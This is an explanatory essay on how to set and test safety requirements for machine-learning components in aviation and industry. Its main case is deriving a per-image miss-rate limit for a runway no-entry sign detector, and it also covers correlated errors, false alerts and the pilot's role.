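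The approach works less well for perception. A guard for a mammogram reader would have to read the mammogram too, probably with another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem for self-driving cars and suggest varied components, several layers of defence and narrower operating conditions. Each can reduce the risk, but the designer again has to estimate how often the layers fail together.

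### Judging the proposed action

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADMITBench* that tests of language models that advise industrial plant operators should judge the action a model proposes separately from its diagnosis. A model might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor but then recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or exceeds the model's authority. It might also fail to find the cause but sensibly recommend holding the plant steady and calling a supervisor.

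ADMITBench turns each recommendation into a structured record and passes it through seven tiers.

| Tier | What it checks | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant's safety case | Rejected |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and matches the plant's state | Rejected |
| T2 | The adviser understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or refers the decision upwards | Rejected |
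| T3 | Procedures and the adviser's authority permit the action | Rejected |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences are acceptable | Rejected |
| T5 | How useful the action is compared with other permitted actions | Lower rank |
| T6 | A reviewer can reconstruct the verdict | Noted for audit |

A recommendation that fails any of T0 to T4 is rejected and gets no overall score, so an elegant explanation can't offset an unsafe action. The checks follow fixed rules, so the same record always gets the same verdict under the same settings. Testers only have to define which actions are acceptable instead of foreseeing every wrong sentence, which solves part of the problem of open-ended errors.

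The verdicts depend on what engineers wrote into the plant's profile, and a missing procedure or an unsuitable simulation can make a bad action pass. The first release covers a chemical reactor and a distillation column, both prepared by the same project, and has no separate set of unseen cases. Misra and colleagues report no results for any model. The release also doesn't record the random seeds used to generate answers, so a tester who wants to repeat a run has to record them separately.

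Even a large set of results would give only a pass rate on chosen cases, and converting that rate into m would require an operational profile for the plant. Misra and colleagues also say that the scheme can't establish how operators will respond to the advice, which would need studies with people.

### Examining an agent like a trainee controller

Air traffic control already has a way to decide whether someone is competent. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts for AI agents the first simulator course that NATS, the British air traffic control company, gives to trainees. Each agent controls simulated traffic in three unseen 30-minute exercises. Instructors grade its safety, control, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a certified assessor gives the final verdict. A candidate must be satisfactory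 in every area to pass.

The team tested two agents. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths, and Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Both failed in January 2025. After changes to its rules, Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety when the team retested it in August.

An examiner can find safety problems that a count of failures misses, as Hawk's result shows. Hawk kept all the aircraft the required distance apart throughout the second round, but the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six occasions when it had failed to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no others follow, whereas Hawk had sometimes relied on being able to give another instruction later. A count of losses of separation would have given Hawk a perfect score, although 90 minutes without a loss can only support an upper limit of about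 two losses per hour.

Carvell and colleagues tested how well experts agree by having at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and agents. The average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is well above chance, and the instructors agreed about as closely on agents as on trainees, but a single instructor's grade is still a rough measurement.

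The main doubt is whether a pass would mean the same for a learned agent as for a person. Examiners can test trainees on a few exercises because they have long experience of how people who pass go on to perform. They have no such experience with neural networks, which may handle one traffic pattern well and fail on another that looks almost the same. Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned system, so the trial doesn't settle this. Both agents also issued instructions themselves rather than advising a controller. The assessment left out human factors and spoken communication, so an agent could pass every part of it and still give a controller advice that is easy to misread.

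## From a flight safety limit to a detector's miss rate

A safety assessment sets a limit per flight hour, but developers of an image recogniser measure its errors per image. Pai derives the per-image figure from the hourly limit for the camera system that warns pilots taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign, and knows of no earlier work that did this systematically. The derivation gives a learned component its own share of an error budget, but it assumes that errors on successive images are independent, and the safety of the result depends heavily on that assumption.

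In this system, a camera films the view ahead of the aircraft and a neural network checks each image for a no-entry sign. If the network detects the sign often enough to satisfy a counting rule, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also brake the aircraft, but Pai leaves that function out, so the system in the study only advises.

### From flight hours to signs

The limit for a missing alert, a minor failure, is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Over an average flight of four hours, that would allow four missing alerts in 1,000 flights. Hardware faults and cockpit warning system malfunctions can also stop an alert, so only part of the allowance, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, is for missed signs. An aircraft meets two no-entry signs on an average flight, and the system could miss either, so the figure is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai still describes this as a limit per taxi operation, but after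 the halving it works as a limit per sign, so the system may miss one sign in 5,000.

### From signs to images

The system first needs to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. The design assumes that the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot reacts in 3 seconds, and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves the system 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign, and it examines 12 images in that time.

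The counting rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

Here, C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12, pᵏ is the chance that the network fails on all of those k images, and the last factor is the chance that it succeeds on all the rest. The sum covers every way to miss the sign, from 7 failures to 12 failures.

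The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets a slightly stricter requirement of 0.1, at which the formula gives one missed sign in 20,000. The network can therefore fail on one image in ten while the system stays within its limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

The highest acceptable miss rate also depends on how many detections the rule requires. In Pai's graph, it is about 0.087 for 7 detections and 0.177 for 5. If the rule requires fewer detections, however, the system will also confirm more signs that aren't there.

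Pai adds a limit on the share of images that the network misses in any one set of 12. The limit is the expected share plus one standard deviation, or 0.187, so the network can miss at most 2 of the 12. But a network that fails independently on 10% of images will miss 3 or more for about 11% of signs. The share missed may be a useful signal during development, but a strict limit on it for every sign would reject a network that meets the other requirements.

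### From a miss rate to a test set

A model's generalisation error is its average error on new data from the conditions of use. For images that contain a sign, this error is the miss rate, so Pai limits it to 0.124.

Nobody can measure the generalisation error exactly, because that would take every image the system will ever receive. Developers instead measure the miss rate on test images, which Pai requires to be at most 0.1. The gap of 0.024 allows for a test set that is, by chance, easier than real use.

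Hoeffding's inequality, a result from probability theory, limits the chance that an average from a sample is far from the true average. Rearranged, it tells a tester how many independent images, n, to collect:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, δ is the largest acceptable chance that the difference exceeds ε, and ln is the natural logarithm. Pai sets ε to half the gap, 0.012, as a safety margin, and δ to 0.001. The formula gives 7.6 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393 images. If the network misses 10% of them, a tester can be at least 99.9% confident that the true rate is between 8.8% and 11.2%, a range entirely below the limit.

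Doubling the precision by halving ε quadruples the number of images needed, but raising the confidence by making δ ten times smaller adds only about 30%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it is conservative, and Pai notes that other methods could justify a smaller sample. For a miss rate near 10%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 6,800 images. Both methods require independent images that the detector was not trained on.

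### The earlier target of 0.19

Pai adapted the system from a case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution, an approximation for counts of rare events, and allowed the network to miss 19% of images under a rule that required 5 detections. Such a system would miss about 4 signs in 10,000 by the binomial formula, twice the limit.

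The change of formula lowers the allowed miss rate only slightly, from 0.19 to about 0.177 on Pai's graph with the same 5-detection rule. Requiring a sixth detection lowers it to 0.124, and Pai's safety margin lowers it to 0.1.

Pai also corrects the fault tree. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function and counted only an unneeded alert as a malfunction. But the network can fail to recognise a sign while all the equipment is working, so Pai classes a missing alert as a malfunction and adds the network's insufficient performance to the tree as a cause, beside random hardware failures. The limit stays at 2 × 10⁻⁴ because Pai keeps the earlier probability figures.

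### When the images fail together

The 12 images come from about 1.2 seconds of video. Low sun that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. Pai accepts that the network's responses to successive images are not independent, because the images are correlated.

The table uses invented failure patterns to show how much this could matter. In every row, the network misses 10% of images overall, so it meets Pai's requirement.

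| Where the missed images fall | Signs missed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate for every sign | 0.005% | A quarter |
| 2% of images for half the signs, 18% for the other half | 0.1% | 5 times |
| Every image for 1% of signs, about 9% for the others | 1% | 50 times |
| Every image for 10% of signs, none for the others | 10% | 500 times |

A network can exceed the limit even if nothing links one image to the next, because some signs are harder to recognise than others, as some tumours are. Lowering the average miss rate may not help. A network that missed only 1% of images would still exceed the limit by a factor of 50 if those images all showed the same 1% of signs.

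Detectors can make the same error for many images in a row. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 images. For 19 seconds, another system tracked an object that didn't exist. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such runs are, but runs this long would be practically impossible if errors were independent from one image to the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car that loses track of a stopped vehicle after 9 consecutive misses and hits it after 5 more. If each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴.

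Assuming independence can also make a system draw the wrong conclusion from its detections. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a car that a tracking program estimates is 99.9% likely to exist. The detector then misses the car three times in a row. If the program treats these as independent misses with a 5% chance each, its estimate falls to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate falls only to 87.5%.

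Whether errors can reasonably be treated as independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for automated driving, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but not errors caused by a reflective car, because the reflection persists from one image to the next. It therefore uses a separate formula for each condition to derive errors on sequences from errors on single images.

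A designer could split the runway-sign limit in the same way. For example, half of it, 1 × 10⁻⁴, could cover signs that the network misses in every image. The other half would still allow independent misses on about 11% of images. The limit on persistent misses would probably be much harder to meet, and a miss rate for single images cannot replace it.

### Pai's reply

Pai replies that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirements, not to show that a network meets them. Testers must use correlated images and check all the requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. A network that always missed the same tenth of signs would pass the requirement for single images but fail the one for signs. This answer works, provided that testers measure missed signs.

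Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong, so requirements derived from them are the minimum needed for safety. This is less convincing, because a requirement based on a middle case doesn't protect against anything worse. If failures can cluster in any pattern, the image miss rate must be below about 0.012% to guarantee that the sign limit is met, which is more than 800 times as strict as 10%.

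A network can also be safe without meeting the 0.1 requirement. Suppose it never recognises a sign in the first 6 images, when the sign is far away, but always does in the last 6. It would miss signs in half of the images but still confirm every one.

The image requirement is therefore best treated as a target for developers, who need a figure to work towards before the whole system exists. Evidence for safety has to come from counting missed signs. About 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the limit with 95% confidence, and about 34,500 would support it with 99.9% confidence, the level Pai uses for images. That is not much more testing than 26,393 independent images would require, since each image may need its own approach. If testers took 12 images from every approach and counted all of them as independent, they would reach 26,393 after 2,200 approaches and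 could greatly overestimate the strength of their evidence.

Durand and colleagues partly deal with this problem in their work on a network that finds runways for landing aircraft. They never put images from the same landing in both the training and test sets, so the test set doesn't contain near-copies of training images. But their 3,488 test images come from only nine flights and provide much less evidence than 3,488 independent images would.

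A developer can also meet a limit by restricting when a system is used. The runway detector's target was 10⁻⁴ failures per approach, but a deliberately shortened analysis estimated 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target. Durand and colleagues suggest either improving the network or using it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target. A similar restriction on the sign detector might exclude night or low sun, but pilots would then have to know when they had no protection.

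### False alerts

Pai's requirements cover only cases where a no-entry sign is present. In the fault tree, the 2 × 10⁻⁴ figure applies to missed signs and false confirmations together, but Pai assigns all of it to missed signs. A network that mistook every airport sign for a no-entry sign could meet all the requirements and still set off alerts all over the airport. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic, and suggests a model with more than two outcomes per image as a next step.

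False positives can cluster too. Suppose the network wrongly detects a no-entry sign in 1% of images. If these errors are independent, the 6-detection rule removes almost all of them. But if the same painted marking causes the error in all 12 images, the rule confirms the false detection. In the extreme case where errors always fill whole sets of 12, ten minutes of taxiing at ten images a second would produce about five false alerts.

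Even a correct detection can lead to a nuisance alert, because most crews will already have seen the sign. An alert can help a distracted crew, but if the system sounds at every confirmed sign, pilots will hear about two alerts per flight, nearly all of them unneeded. Limiting the network's errors would not reduce these alerts, so the designer would also have to consider when the system should stay silent, such as when the aircraft is already braking.

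Engineers can set limits on false positives and false negatives together. In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues describe a NASA method for doing this with equipment that triggers launch aborts on crewed rockets.

### Counting the pilot twice

Pai's derivation accounts for the pilot through the severity grade and a fixed reaction time of 3 seconds, but it doesn't include a probability that the pilot misreads the alert, ignores it or reacts late. If the system confirms a sign at the last moment and the pilot takes 4 seconds to react, the aircraft will overshoot its stopping point by about 15 metres. If pilots failed to respond properly to one correct alert in 100, those failures would outnumber the permitted missed signs by 50 to 1.

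Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* bases the development assurance level of a similar sign detector on the pilot's role. The detector is level D (minor failures) if it assists a pilot who is fully in charge, level C (major failures) if it also makes emergency stops, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis by itself. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) develops the level C version.

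The table applies the FAA's stricter limits to Pai's example and keeps every other step the same.

| Grade of a missing alert | Limit per sign | Image miss rate allowed if errors are independent | Approaches without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% | 15,000 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6% | 1.5 million |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3% | 150 million |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6% | 15,000 million |

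The binomial formula implies that a network that misses 1.6% of images would be good enough even if a missing alert were catastrophic. This is hard to believe, and it shows how much of the calculated safety comes from assuming that misses are independent.

Grading a missing alert as minor instead of major makes the limit 100 times looser. If an unnoticed sign would have major consequences, this amounts to assuming that pilots notice 99 of every 100 signs the system misses, which may be reasonable. But a designer who then adds the pilot to the error budget, and sets h_w (the chance that the pilot fails when the system gives no alert) to 1%, counts the pilot's lookout twice. The limit for the system would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻² per sign, and the network could miss about 27% of images. Counting the lookout twice would be justified only if pilots overlooked just one sign in 10,000.

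Pai avoids this by leaving the pilot out of the budget. Alternatively, a designer can grade the final outcome, where an aircraft enters a restricted area because both the system and the pilot missed the sign. If that counts as major, the same steps give a joint limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign. If pilots overlook 1% of the signs that the system misses, the system may miss 2 × 10⁻⁴ of all signs, which is Pai's figure. If they come to rely on the alert and overlook 10%, it may miss only 2 × 10⁻⁵.

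Grading the final outcome usefully turns the assumption about pilots into a number that researchers can test. They would have to measure that number on the signs the system misses, because glare can hide a sign from both the camera and the pilot. Distracted crews, who most need the alert, would probably overlook far more than 1%.

### Later work

Later work has extended this kind of derivation mainly to other types of model. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) addresses regression, in which a model estimates a quantity instead of choosing a category, one of the extensions Pai had called for. The thesis proposes an exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is above a set threshold, and applies it to a helicopter system that helps pilots line up with a runway. It leaves converting this rate to a failure probability per flight hour for future work. A 2026 FAA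 report by Paul, Prince and colleagues also uses runway alignment as its example and assesses safety at several levels to find failure conditions specific to AI.

Researchers in robotics and driving have made some progress on correlated errors. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses a cautious detection probability to calculate how safely a robot can travel, to allow for correlation over time. *TRIM* (2026) points out that existing monitors for object detectors generally check each frame separately, so they struggle to recognise a persistent failure.

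Pai's work has also informed the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on machine learning. EUROCAE lists a separate report on human factors in safety-related AI as a draft due at the end of 2026. No version of Pai's method seems to include both false alerts and the pilot's response yet.
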